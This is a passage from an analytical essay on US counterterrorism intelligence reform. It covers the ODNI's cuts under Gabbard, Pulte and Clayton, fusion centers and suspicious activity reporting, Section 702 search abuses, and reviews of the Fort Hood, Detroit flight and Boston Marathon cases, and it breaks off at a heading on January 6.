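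Pillar's observation that the post had used up three able directors in five years has held up less well. James Clapper, who took over in 2010, stayed for more than six years. He had run two of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and overseen all of them as under secretary of defense, so he already knew the people whose cooperation he needed. His tenure suggests that the right person could do the job with the president's support.

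Pillar is right that the CIA could have reported Mihdhar's visa under existing rules, but he does not answer the Commission's complaint that no one managed the case once it crossed from one agency to another. The NCTC was meant to address that complaint. Pillar's criticism applies mainly to the DNI, though he mentions that both bodies were criticized after a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit in December 2009.

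### The cuts under Gabbard

The office began to shrink in 2025. President Trump had long believed that a "deep state" of security officials was working against him. Many Republicans in Congress and some former intelligence officials complained instead that the office had outgrown its purpose.

On August 20, 2025, his DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0". ODNI (2025) said it would cut the office by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* for the same launch put the cut at nearly 50 percent. However, Defense One (2025) reported that the office had already shrunk from just under 2,000 people to about 1,500, and that losing another 200 would bring the reduction to about 35 percent. The office had about 1,300 people in June 2026, which supports that estimate.

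The plan folded the three centers on foreign influence, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity into other parts of the office. It closed a group that wrote long-range forecasts and moved the National Intelligence University to the Pentagon's National Defense University. ODNI listed a combined $86 million in savings for the three centers and the university, about an eighth of the $700 million total it claimed. That total was under 1 percent of the national intelligence budget request for 2026, which was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

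ODNI gave political reasons for closing the influence center, which it accused of helping to suppress free speech. Its main argument, though, was that separate centers for foreign influence, proliferation and cyber threats were redundant because the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the whole intelligence community, already followed those subjects. That argument was reasonable as long as the council kept its analysts.

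### Pulte's forty days

Gabbard announced in May 2026 that she would resign. Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, to replace her temporarily. Trump said of the office, "I'd like to see it smaller" (Banco, 2026, *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*). According to CNN, he publicly instructed Pulte to send staff back to "their home agencies".

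Pulte took over on June 19. In his first round of cuts, he fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. On July 28, the day the Senate confirmed his successor, he announced a fifth round and claimed a total cut of about 30 percent.

Lillis and colleagues could not confirm that figure, and a spokeswoman for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said Pulte had not given the committee the information to check it. Data the administration gave Congress a week earlier showed that about 200 of the 1,300 people, or about 15 percent, had left since June 1, some of them under Gabbard. Pulte's claim could be right only if his last rounds removed about as many people as all the earlier ones.

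About 20 people left the National Intelligence Council or lost their posts there, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The council was supposed to take on the work of the centers Gabbard had closed. The cuts did not affect the NCTC much, officials said.

Before he left, Pulte argued with John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, over how much to black out in documents about foreign interference in the 2020 election. Pulte wanted to publish more, but after both men raised their voices, he gave way. Gabbard's standing had been little better. In *U.S. Senate confirms Jay Clayton to replace Bill Pulte*, Del Valle cites several people who said the White House had often left her out of meetings, including those before American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. By the summer of 2026 Ratcliffe was in effect the president's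 chief intelligence adviser, the role Congress had taken from the CIA's director in 2004.

### Bills to shrink the office

Cotton has said he favours "downsizing, if not outright eliminating" the office, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but his bills stop short of abolition. In June 2025 he and four other Republicans introduced the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Community Efficiency and Effectiveness Act of 2025* (2025), which would cap the office at 650 full-time staff, closer to what the Commission had in mind for the director's own staff. The bill would also eliminate the director's authority to transfer personnel, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. That would take back some of the little power over other agencies that Congress granted in 2004. In May 2026 a bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) included a section to repeal "various positions, units, centers,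 councils, and offices".

Few Democrats defended the office at its old size. In a joint statement quoted by CBS News, Warner and Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, said there was room for "responsible reductions" but that large cuts beyond those of 2025 could endanger the work Congress created the office to do. Warner's own bill concerned who would lead the office. *Warner Introduces Bill to Prevent Unqualified Appointees from Overriding Senate-Confirmed Intelligence Leadership* (2026), published by his office, describes a stronger line of succession, so that a vacancy would go to an experienced official whom the Senate had already confirmed.

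John Sipher, who once ran the CIA's Russia operations, wants to dismantle the office for a different reason. In an article quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he wrote that Congress built it to keep intelligence from fragmenting, but it has become "another perch" from which politicians can bend intelligence. His worry resembles the Commission's concern about concentrating power, but even a weak DNI turned out to be vulnerable, because a loyal appointee with access to every agency's secrets is enough to create the danger he describes.

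### Clayton's repairs

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer who had been the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, by 51 votes to 47. He had told senators that the office should stay lean, coordinate and keep out of operations, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence*. He did not propose to rebuild the office, and a few current and former officials expected it to decline under him.

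Clayton's first months went somewhat differently. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that he was trying to restore the office's traditional work of analysis and coordination. According to a summary by the news agency Interfax (2026), he in effect disbanded a group that declassified intelligence about alleged election interference and kept clashing with the CIA, resumed briefings to Congress that had stopped under Gabbard, and moved or dismissed a number of senior officials. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, describes the changes as an effort to undo his two predecessors' work. In November he began asking some of the officers the office had sent home to come back, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

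These accounts rely mostly on unnamed officials, and it is too early to know how many people will return. A post at the ODNI used to help an officer's career, but by July it was one to avoid. Clayton's influence may depend less on the office than on his other jobs. He also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force and is acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

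### Why the office was easy to shrink

None of this required Congress to repeal the 2004 Act. The president could listen to the CIA's director instead of the DNI, and an acting DNI could send borrowed officers back to their agencies. The DNI mostly coordinated agencies that kept their own staff and money, and a president who loses interest can let that coordination lapse.

The Department of Homeland Security is much harder to take apart than the ODNI, because its agencies brought their budgets, employees and legal powers with them. It has grown while the ODNI has shrunk. The NCTC doesn't fit this pattern well, since it also relies on borrowed staff but has so far suffered little damage. Congress gave it a definite job, analyzing terrorism, and politicians probably have less to gain from being seen to cut that.

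Even that protection may weaken as memories of September 11 fade. Marc Polymeropoulos, a former CIA officer who worked largely on the Middle East, told NPR in the report carried by WYSO that counterterrorism now ranks behind China, Russia, the border and drug trafficking. He does not expect it to become a priority again until an attack causes mass casualties.

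## What did pooling information through fusion centers achieve, and what did it cost?

The Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence were the most visible responses to September 11. Another response left every agency in place and changed what information they could share. By late November 2002, lawmakers and judges had removed the legal barriers to sharing information between intelligence and criminal investigators. Congress then ordered a government-wide system for sharing terrorism information, and state and local governments opened fusion centers, where police and federal staff pool and analyse threat information.

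### How the wall came down

The wall grew out of a reading of the 1978 surveillance law, FISA, under which foreign intelligence had to be the "primary purpose" of a wiretap or search. Officials had to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. Section 218 of the Patriot Act, signed on October 26, 2001, changed this to "a significant purpose", so the government could also want a prosecution. Section 504 allowed intelligence agents to consult criminal investigators about terrorism and spying. Section 203 allowed investigators to share information from grand juries and criminal wiretaps with intelligence officials.

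In March 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft rewrote the 1995 procedures to let prosecutors advise agents on starting, running and expanding FISA surveillance, which Janet Reno had forbidden. In May the surveillance court accepted most of his rules, but it barred prosecutors from making such recommendations and required them to invite the Justice Department's FISA lawyers to their meetings with agents. The judges had some reason for distrust, because the government had admitted errors in about 75 earlier FISA applications, including misstatements about how far it had kept criminal and intelligence investigators apart.

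The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a three-judge panel created in 1978 that had never heard a case. On November 18, 2002, in *In re Sealed Case*, the panel ruled for the government and went further than section 218 required, holding that the 1978 law had never demanded the wall. The judges reasoned that imprisoning a spy or terrorist is one way to protect the country from him, so the old test wrongly treated prosecution and foreign intelligence as opposites. Under the new test, the government could use FISA as long as it had a realistic option of dealing with the target other than by prosecution. It could not use FISA merely to gather evidence of a past crime, or to pursue ordinary crimes unconnected to foreign intelligence.

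Only the government was a party to the appeal. Civil liberties groups filed briefs, but the Supreme Court later refused to let them intervene to challenge the result. The constitutional question came up again in a lawsuit by Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom the FBI had wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. In 2007, a federal judge held that the "significant purpose" test violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Two years later, an appeals court threw out her ruling because Mayfield had no standing to bring the claim, and it did not decide whether the test was constitutional.

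The Justice Department's best example of the benefit came from Portland, Oregon, where agents investigating a group that had tried to join the Taliban learned that one member had talked about attacking Jewish targets. The Department argued in 2004 that, before the Patriot Act, prosecutors would have had to either arrest him early or lose sight of him. Instead, intelligence agents kept watching him under FISA while prosecutors built a case against the whole group. The Department was defending a law that Congress would soon have to renew, so it had a strong reason to choose a flattering case, but its explanation is plausible.

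The change would also have ended the FBI's August 2001 argument over who could look for Khalid al Mihdhar, partly because the new law was much harder to misread than the 1995 procedures.

### From need to know to a duty to share

Lifting a ban on sharing information does not give officials a reason to share it. The 9/11 Commission noticed that officials faced legal and career risks if they disclosed too much and earned little credit for sharing. It wanted to replace the "need to know" culture with one of "need to share".

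Under a duty to share, the agency that holds information has to justify refusing a request, whereas under need to know the person asking has to justify making it. Mike McConnell, the second Director of National Intelligence (DNI), called the duty to share a "responsibility to provide" and put it into Intelligence Community Directive 501, which he signed in January 2009. Agencies had to let cleared analysts elsewhere discover that a piece of intelligence existed, even when they did not automatically release its contents. An agency could still refuse a request, but the dispute could go up to the DNI.

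The intelligence law of 2004 had taken a similar approach to terrorism information across the whole government. Section 1016 required the president to create an Information Sharing Environment, a set of common rules and technical standards to connect the systems that federal, state and local agencies already had. A program manager would oversee it. The *Preparedness Grants Manual*, a guide for recipients of federal homeland security grants, describes this environment as "decentralized, and coordinated". Each agency would keep its own databases rather than merge them into a single national file.

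Progress was slow, even though the reform required no merger. The GAO put terrorism information sharing on its list of high-risk government programs in 2005 and removed it only in 2017. By then the government had set common standards and could measure some of the results.

### Inside a fusion center

According to the West Virginia Fusion Center, a few states opened fusion centers soon after the attacks, and Bush approved a national network of them in 2006. Congress put the federal role into law the next year. A section of the U.S. Code, *Department of Homeland Security State, Local, and Regional Fusion Center Initiative*, requires the secretary of homeland security to advise and assist the centers, help connect them to the Information Sharing Environment, and run training exercises with them.

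The secretary of homeland security does not command the fusion centers. DHS describes them as "locally owned and operated" and counts their independence from federal agencies as a strength. A typical center belongs to a state police force or a group of local governments. Its analysts work beside people on loan from nearby police departments, the FBI and the DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A). Some centers also have staff from fire services, health departments or private companies. The centers send information from local police to Washington and add local context to the information Washington sends back.

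State and local governments share the cost of fusion centers with Washington, and federal grants often pay for analysts, software and training. Joseph Mabin, a deputy chief of the Kansas City police, told the House Homeland Security Committee in February 2026 that federal grants helped establish the regional fusion center there and still help sustain it (Mabin 2026, *Written Statement of Joseph Mabin*). At the same hearing, Mike Sena, who runs the northern California center and heads the centers' national association, put the network at 80 centers and more than 3,200 people, an average of about 40 per center.

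Sena also described a case in which the arrangement worked as intended. Days before the Super Bowl that month in Santa Clara, California, the fusion center in Sacramento found a man posting online that he meant to fly a drone into the closed airspace over the stadium. He had a conviction for doing the same thing in 2017, when he dropped objects from the drone. Sacramento passed the lead to Sena's center, which alerted everyone guarding the stadium, and police in Sacramento seized the drone. Nobody suggested that the man was a terrorist, but a clue found in one city reached the people who needed it in another, a small success of the kind that was missing in January 2000.

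### How a suspicious activity report travels

The centers' most systematic source of information is the suspicious activity report. The Los Angeles police began collecting these in a standard form in 2008, and federal officials spread the idea through a nationwide program. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a patrol officer finds a man photographing the security cameras and gates of a dam:

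1. The officer writes a report, and a supervisor checks it.
2. The police department sends it to the fusion center. An analyst there searches other records and compares the man's conduct with a federal list of behaviours, such as entering a restricted area or asking unusual questions about a building's security.
3. If the conduct is on the list, the analyst judges whether it is "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or a related crime. If so, the analyst enters the report in a national database that runs on eGuardian, the FBI's unclassified system for threat reports.
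4. Police and analysts elsewhere can now find it. The nearest Joint Terrorism Task Force, an FBI-led squad that includes local officers, decides whether to investigate.

The third step caused a long legal dispute. "Reasonably indicative" is a lower bar than "reasonable suspicion", which federal rules normally require before police put someone in a shared criminal intelligence database. Five Californians who believed they were the subjects of such reports sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. One was James Prigoff, a photographer in his eighties. Security guards had stopped him from photographing a well-known work of public art painted on a gas tank in Boston, and FBI agents later came to ask about him at his home in Sacramento. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the lower standard, finding that the government had considered the stricter test and had adequate reasons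 for rejecting it.

The government defends the low bar for reporting by arguing that a report that seems trivial in one city may matter when combined with one from another. That holds only when both reports concern the same person or place, and the low bar also brings in many more innocent people like Prigoff.

### What the Senate investigators found in 2012

The staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations conducted the most thorough outside review of the centers, a two-year inquiry requested by Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican. Coburn and Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman, released the report, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, in October 2012.

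The staff read tens of thousands of pages of documents and interviewed current and former officials. The inquiry centered on all 610 draft intelligence reports that DHS officers posted at fusion centers sent to headquarters between April 1, 2009, and April 30, 2010. Headquarters reviewed each draft before sharing it with the rest of the intelligence community.

| Draft reports, April 2009 to April 2010 | Number |
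|---|---|
| Filed by DHS officers at fusion centers | 610 |
| Never published | 188 |
| Published, unclassified | 386 |
| Of those 386, related in some way to terrorism | 94 |

DHS never published 31 percent of the drafts. Reviewers cancelled many because they contained nothing useful, and about 40 because they might violate the privacy or civil liberties of Americans. One officer reported a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members to be courteous to the police. Another reported two men in a boat who seemed to be fishing oddly near the Mexican border. The reviewers were right to cancel such drafts, but DHS kept some of the cancelled drafts for a year or more.

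Of the 94 published reports on terrorism, more than a quarter repeated information that the FBI was already distributing by a faster route. Many came out months after DHS had received the information. One drew on a months-old Justice Department press release. Without the duplicates, about 70 of the original 610, or roughly one in nine, were unclassified, about terrorism and possibly new.

The subcommittee's staff found no report from those thirteen months that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. They described the reporting as "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely, sometimes endangering citizens' civil liberties". They also examined the cases DHS had cited as successes and found none in which a fusion center had made a clear and unique contribution to stopping a terrorist.

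The investigators had as much trouble establishing the cost. DHS could say only that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centers since 2003. It gave states large grants that they divided among many purposes, and it did not track how much reached the centers. The staff traced spending in a few places and found that San Diego had bought 55 flat-screen televisions. Officials there said the televisions were for monitoring open sources, which they conceded meant watching the news. Arizona had spent money on a wiretap room, a police tool unrelated to fusing information. DHS also counted centers that did not exist, and insisted that Wyoming had one though state officials said it did not.

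DHS had already commissioned an assessment in 2010 that found widespread gaps in the centers' basic ability to share information. According to the subcommittee, DHS first denied that the assessment existed and then argued about whether Congress could see it.

### The replies

DHS called the subcommittee's report out of date, inaccurate and misleading. The department's spokesman said the investigators had refused to review relevant intelligence and misunderstood the federal role, which was to support centers that belonged to the states. Dansky (2012) of the ACLU wrote that month that the full Senate Homeland Security Committee had also denounced the report, in a statement crediting the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The committee's chairman was Joseph Lieberman, whose bill had been the model for DHS.

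Some of these objections are fair. The sample was more than two years old at publication and came from a young network. It also covered only reports that DHS officers wrote for Washington, so it left out work such as helping a county sheriff find a suspect or sending a good suspicious activity report straight to the FBI. The objection about local ownership is weaker, because the subcommittee was chiefly criticising DHS, which had hired and trained the officers and paid out the grants. Local ownership also does not help explain why the cost estimate was uncertain by more than $1 billion.

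The House Committee on Homeland Security, which oversees DHS, took a milder view. Its Republican staff visited 32 centers and reported in 2013 that the network was valuable but did not work together as cohesively as it should. On a 2014 web page, *Information Sharing and State and Local Fusion Centers*, the committee endorsed "a robust two-way flow of information" and promised rigorous oversight. The two inquiries contradict each other less than they appear to, because the committee's staff had mostly asked people at the centers what they did and what they needed, and had not read a complete set of their output.

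The GAO found in late 2014 that DHS was assessing the centers' capabilities every year but still could not accurately account for the federal money they received. DHS's *2018 National Network of Fusion Centers Final Report* and *2019 Fusion Centers Assessment Summary of Findings* show that the annual assessments continued, using the same method in both years. DHS collects data from the centers and their partners and scores the centers on selected measures of "key outputs and direct outcomes". It put the detailed 2019 results on a restricted government network. The assessments help with managing the centers because they show which ones lack trained analysts or a privacy policy, but they do not replace the subcommittee's exercise, in which outsiders read the centers' reports and asked whether each one gave anyone new information.

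### From terrorism to all crimes and hazards

Most centers began with a focus on terrorism and later broadened it. When Congressional Research Service researchers interviewed officials at the centers in 2007, fewer than 15 percent described their mission as solely counterterrorism. The rest had taken on all crimes, or all hazards, which includes natural disasters. The *Fusion Center Educational Memo* (2026) from NACCHO, an association of local health officials, lists public health emergencies and environmental hazards alongside terrorism and crime.

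Police departments had good reasons to want this, since they supply many of the staff and deal with robberies every day but almost never with terrorists. A center that worked only on terrorism would also have idle analysts. In the weeks before the 2026 Super Bowl, Sena's analysts supported an operation against human trafficking in which more than 60 agencies offered help to 83 victims, ten of them children, and arrested 29 suspected traffickers. That may be the most valuable result in his testimony, though it is far from what Congress intended in 2004.

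A case from Missouri suggests that fusion centers can drift into monitoring lawful politics, a pattern the Church Committee had described. In February 2009 the state's center sent police a report on the militia movement. It suggested that militia members often supported Ron Paul, Bob Barr or Chuck Baldwin, who had all run for president the year before, and it listed political bumper stickers among the signs to look for. After an outcry, the head of the state highway patrol withdrew the report and the state apologised to the three men.

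The other case comes from Boston, where the ACLU of Massachusetts and the National Lawyers Guild sued the city's police for files and published them in 2012 as *Policing Dissent*. Officers had written intelligence reports on peace groups, including Veterans for Peace, and on a church panel where the historian Howard Zinn spoke. The department's fusion center kept these reports in its database, some with labels such as "extremists", although they described no crime. The center's rules required it to delete such reports after 90 days, but it kept some for years.

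Immigration enforcement has raised a similar problem. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group in New York, argues that states with laws against helping to deport people undermine those laws when their police share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement through fusion centers. Its report opens with a message that an immigration agent at Colorado's center sent in 2019: "Good hunting!" The group opposes such enforcement and wrote to persuade, but it identifies a real weakness. A law that forbids state police to assist a federal agency has little effect if the agency works in the same office and has access to the same records.

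Responsibility is hard to assign in such cases. State employees wrote the Missouri report at a center that received federal funding, using guidance from several governments. DHS can say that the center belongs to Missouri, while Missouri can point out that it is part of a national network. Full consolidation would at least have made a single official responsible.

### Diplomatic cables on a shared network

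Pooling also increased the damage one person could do. After September 11 the State Department, with money from the Pentagon, set up a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. It put diplomats' cables on the military's network for secret material, so that soldiers and analysts could find the ones they needed without knowing whom to ask. Hundreds of thousands of people could use that network.

In the spring of 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad, used a simple download program to copy more than 250,000 cables from American embassies all over the world. Most had nothing to do with Iraq. She took them out on a disc and sent them to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents. She also took war logs and other files, bringing the total to about 700,000 documents. A court martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison in 2013, and President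 Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

When WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing the cables in November 2010, the State Department cut the database off from the military network. In effect, it returned to sharing information on a need-to-know basis. Analysts who had relied on the cables for ordinary work lost access to them because of a leak they had no part in.

Weak security also contributed to Manning's leak. Nobody noticed that her account was downloading hundreds of thousands of cables, and the computers in her office let users copy files to discs. In response, Obama issued an executive order in October 2011 that set up a task force on insider threats and required agencies to monitor their classified networks. The order did not end leaks by insiders. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had posted secret documents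 about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group. He worked in computer support and did not need to read any of them for his job.

In June 2020 hackers took 269 gigabytes of files from a Texas company that ran websites for many fusion centers and for police associations, and activists published the files as "BlueLeaks". They included bulletins about the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, along with names, bank details and telephone numbers. The centers had separate websites, but one break-in exposed many of them because they had hired the same contractor.

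### Searching the pooled surveillance data

The other harm comes from how people with access use shared data, even if they never leak it. Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, allows the NSA to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target, including their messages with Americans. The FBI receives part of this collection and can search it, even by an American's name, if the search is reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

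FBI staff broke that rule on a large scale. In an April 2022 opinion that the government released a year later, the surveillance court described improper searches for people suspected of taking part in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, and for 133 people arrested during the Floyd protests. In one batch, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the search terms had a sufficient link to foreign influence. Press reports on the opinion counted more than 278,000 improper searches over several years.

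Much of this was error rather than deliberate spying on opponents. Many staff misunderstood the standard, and the FBI's software encouraged mistakes because it searched the section 702 data along with the Bureau's other files unless the user opted out. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI made users opt in instead and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. By the ODNI's count, the number of Americans' names and other identifiers that the FBI searched for fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to about 5,500 in 2024. Congress wrote tighter limits into the law in April 2024 but narrowly rejected a requirement that agents get a warrant first.

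Twenty years earlier, FBI agents had misread a rule in the other direction and shared too little. In both periods, they seem to have followed their colleagues' habits, or whatever the computer did, more than the written rule. The fall in searches after 2022 suggests that much of the pooled access had been unnecessary, although some of the lost searches may have been useful.

### Cuts, and an order against "information silos"

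The Trump administration used the language of the September 11 reforms for a different purpose. On March 20, 2025, the president signed an executive order titled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give officials designated by the president or his appointees full access to unclassified records and systems, and to remove rules that hindered sharing them. It also claimed "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money. The order's stated targets were fraud and waste, but the records most affected, such as those on benefits, taxes and health, also contain addresses, which immigration officers wanted.

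Opponents went to court, mostly relying on the Privacy Act of 1974 and on laws that protect particular kinds of records. Congress passed the Privacy Act shortly before the Church Committee began its work, partly so that information people gave to one agency would not travel freely to others. The results have been mixed:

- A judge in Maryland barred the Department of Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting team, from personal records at the Social Security Administration. The Supreme Court lifted the ban in June 2025 while the case went on. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in a filing that members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.
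- A judge in California stopped the health department in August 2025 from giving immigration officers the Medicaid records of people in the states that had sued. In December he allowed it to hand over basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.
- A judge in Washington blocked the Internal Revenue Service in November 2025 from passing taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers, after it had already supplied about 47,000.

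Each of these rulings depends on the law covering the records in question, so none decides whether the government may combine its files in general.

Meanwhile the administration tried to shrink I&A, the DHS office that Congress had made responsible for sharing intelligence with the states. In July 2025 reporters learned that DHS planned to cut it from about 1,000 employees to 275. Associations of police chiefs, sheriffs and fusion centers protested, as did members of Congress, and DHS paused the plan within days. The plan seems inconsistent with the administration's attack on information silos that year, but critics had called I&A ineffective since the Senate report, and civil liberties groups had long wanted it smaller.

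The argument over I&A continued into 2026. In February Sena asked the House committee to ensure that any reform strengthened I&A's presence in the field. In his view one officer in a large city is not enough, and he noted that I&A had sent 14 people to help his center with the Super Bowl. NACCHO's July memo still described the I&A officers inside the centers as the link between local reporting and federal intelligence. DHS (2022) had promised to support the centers in a strategy that runs only to the end of 2026.

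Sena's own list of gaps is the best guide to how far pooling has progressed. Tips still arrive by several routes, and no single process combines them. State and local staff wait too long for security clearances. DHS and FBI systems do not fully connect with those of the states, so analysts type the same information into several systems. During the Super Bowl, several information-sharing platforms were running at once.

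## Did the merged system catch later plots?

By 2009 the main reforms were in place. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) and the Department of Homeland Security were running, and the FBI had expanded its Joint Terrorism Task Forces from 34 to 101, according to Treverton's *Intelligence Gathering And Reform*. The agencies had merged only in part, but each could see far more of the others' information.

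It is hard to tell whether the reforms stopped attacks. We can't observe what would have happened without them, and agencies keep many of their successes secret. During the same years, the government also went to war in Afghanistan, tightened visa and airport rules, and killed much of al Qaeda's leadership.

Large attacks are also rare. If they come at random, on average once every $T$ years, the chance of seeing none in 25 years is $e^{-25/T}$. That is about 8 percent if the average is one attack a decade, 61 percent if it is one every fifty years and 78 percent if it is one a century. The absence of another September 11 since 2001 is therefore strong evidence of improvement only if such attacks would otherwise have been expected at least about once a decade.

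Counts of smaller plots have a different problem, because the number of people attempting attacks also changes. *A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), a Senate report on the Fort Hood shooting, cites 21 homegrown Islamist plots between September 2001 and May 2009, and 22 in the following eighteen months.

### Fort Hood, November 2009

Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, on November 5, 2009. During his medical training, an instructor and a colleague each called him a "ticking time bomb", but his Army officer evaluations presented his preoccupation with violent extremism as praiseworthy research.

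The FBI had the sixteen messages that Hasan sent between December 2008 and June 2009 to Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born extremist cleric in Yemen, who replied twice. The Webster Commission, an independent panel led by a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, found that the San Diego task force read the first two messages, worried that the writer was a military officer, and asked the Washington task force to look into him.

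The FBI's Washington office took five months to respond. It searched some databases, read Hasan's flattering evaluations and decided that he was not involved in terrorism. The San Diego office thought the review was inadequate but dropped the matter to avoid a bureaucratic confrontation. Nobody told FBI headquarters about the disagreement or Hasan's commanders about the messages.

Lieberman and Collins concluded that the two departments together had enough information to detect Hasan's radicalisation, but none on the time, place or nature of an attack. They also worried that the task forces were becoming "appendages of the FBI", because members on loan from other agencies lacked access to key records. The Webster Commission found mistakes but no misconduct. In *Statement of Mark F. Giuliano* (Giuliano 2012), the FBI reported that it had agreed within weeks of the shooting to notify the Defense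 Department when it investigated military personnel, and had since issued guidance for settling disputes between offices.

The case closely resembles the FBI's half-hearted search for Khalid al Mihdhar in August 2001, although in 2009 both offices were working through the joint squads meant to prevent such failures.

### The Detroit flight, December 2009

Seven weeks later Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 descended toward Detroit. It caught fire but did not explode, and the people on board restrained him. The government already had several clues:

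- The NSA had intercepted leaders of al Qaeda's branch in Yemen discussing a Nigerian who was apparently training for an attack, according to NPR's *Despite Information, Suspect Slipped Through Cracks* (2010).
- On November 18 his father told American embassy officers in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen.
- He had a valid US visa, but an official searching for it left one letter out of his name and found nothing.

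The White House (2010) published its review of the Christmas Day attack within two weeks. It found that analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC had access to the information but did not piece it together. It also found that the barriers between agencies before September 11 had "largely been overcome" and that a lack of information sharing did not appear to have contributed to the failure. *Mass of Data, Analysis Failures Main Culprits of Christmas Day Attack* (ASIS International, 2010) reported that Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the 9/11 Commission, agreed that the failure was one of analysis.

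The government had given the CIA and the NCTC overlapping jobs so that one could catch what the other missed. Both missed Abdulmutallab, partly because they were concentrating on attacks that the group behind his plot was preparing against Americans in Yemen. This is a correlated error, a mistake that several bodies make together because they share data, methods or assumptions.

The reviewers also found that nobody had taken responsibility for following the threat through. Congress had created the NCTC partly in response to the same complaint about the Kuala Lumpur case. Even so, the White House concluded that no reorganisation was necessary.

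The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) found exceptions to "shared but not assembled," though the description is mostly right. The CIA did not send out a key report until after the attack, and an FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because her computer profile was set up incorrectly. The committee listed fourteen points of failure. Roughly sorted, four concern reports that did not reach someone who needed them. The other ten concern weak searches, missed connections, rigid watchlist rules and similar lapses by people who could have done more with the information they had.

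A third inquiry supports the sceptics of "connecting the dots". The Intelligence Community Review Panel, made up of four current and former officials, wrote in its *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) that the phrase "trivializes the challenge" of sorting thousands of messages a day. The panel preferred Roberta Wohlstetter's language of signals and noise, but it still thought the connections could have been found. It explained that nobody found them because, at each step of the watchlisting process, someone assumed that someone else had done the thorough check.

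The panel considered merging the CIA's and the NCTC's terrorism analysts. It thought their rivalry wasted effort but rejected a merger because the two bodies had different legal powers and access to different data.

After the attack the NCTC created a group to pursue thin but interesting leads, and Treverton reports that its watchlists grew while complaints about mistaken matches fell. The panel was less comfortable because nominations to the watchlists had soared and warnings had become so common that the agencies risked creating noise.

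### The Boston Marathon, April 2013

On April 15, 2013, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 200. Russia's security service had warned the FBI about Tamerlan in a March 2011 memorandum, which gave the wrong date of birth for him and described him as a follower of radical Islam who was preparing to join underground groups in the Caucasus.

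The Inspectors General (2014) of four agencies found that an agent on the Boston task force searched databases and interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents, then closed the case after three months without finding a link to terrorism. He did not contact the local police, visit Tsarnaev's mosque, or ask about the trip to Russia. That September the Russians sent the CIA essentially the same warning. The CIA passed it to the NCTC, the FBI, Homeland Security and the State Department, and the NCTC put Tsarnaev on the watchlist. Tsarnaev went to Russia three months later, as the Russians had warned, and nobody reopened the case.

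The Hill's *Justice report avoids faulting agencies for Boston bombing* quotes the inspectors general's conclusion that the agencies "generally shared information and followed procedures appropriately". That fairly describes the federal agencies. But Boston's police commissioner told Congress in May 2013 that his department had not heard about the warning before the bombing, even though some of his officers served on the task force. Those officers could have found the closed case in the FBI's tracking system if they had known to look for it.

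*Report faults FBI work before Boston Marathon attack* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reported that a more thorough investigation might have turned up signs of Tsarnaev's growing militancy, but the inspectors general did not claim that it would have prevented the bombing. When they had staff run the database searches that the agent had skipped, the results added little. *Russia withheld intel before Boston attack* (Associated Press) reported that Russia had also held back some information until after the attack. Of the four cases, Boston gives the least support to the idea that pooling failed, because the warning reached nearly everyone but contained too little to show what Tsarnaev would do.

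### The Capitol, January 6, 2021

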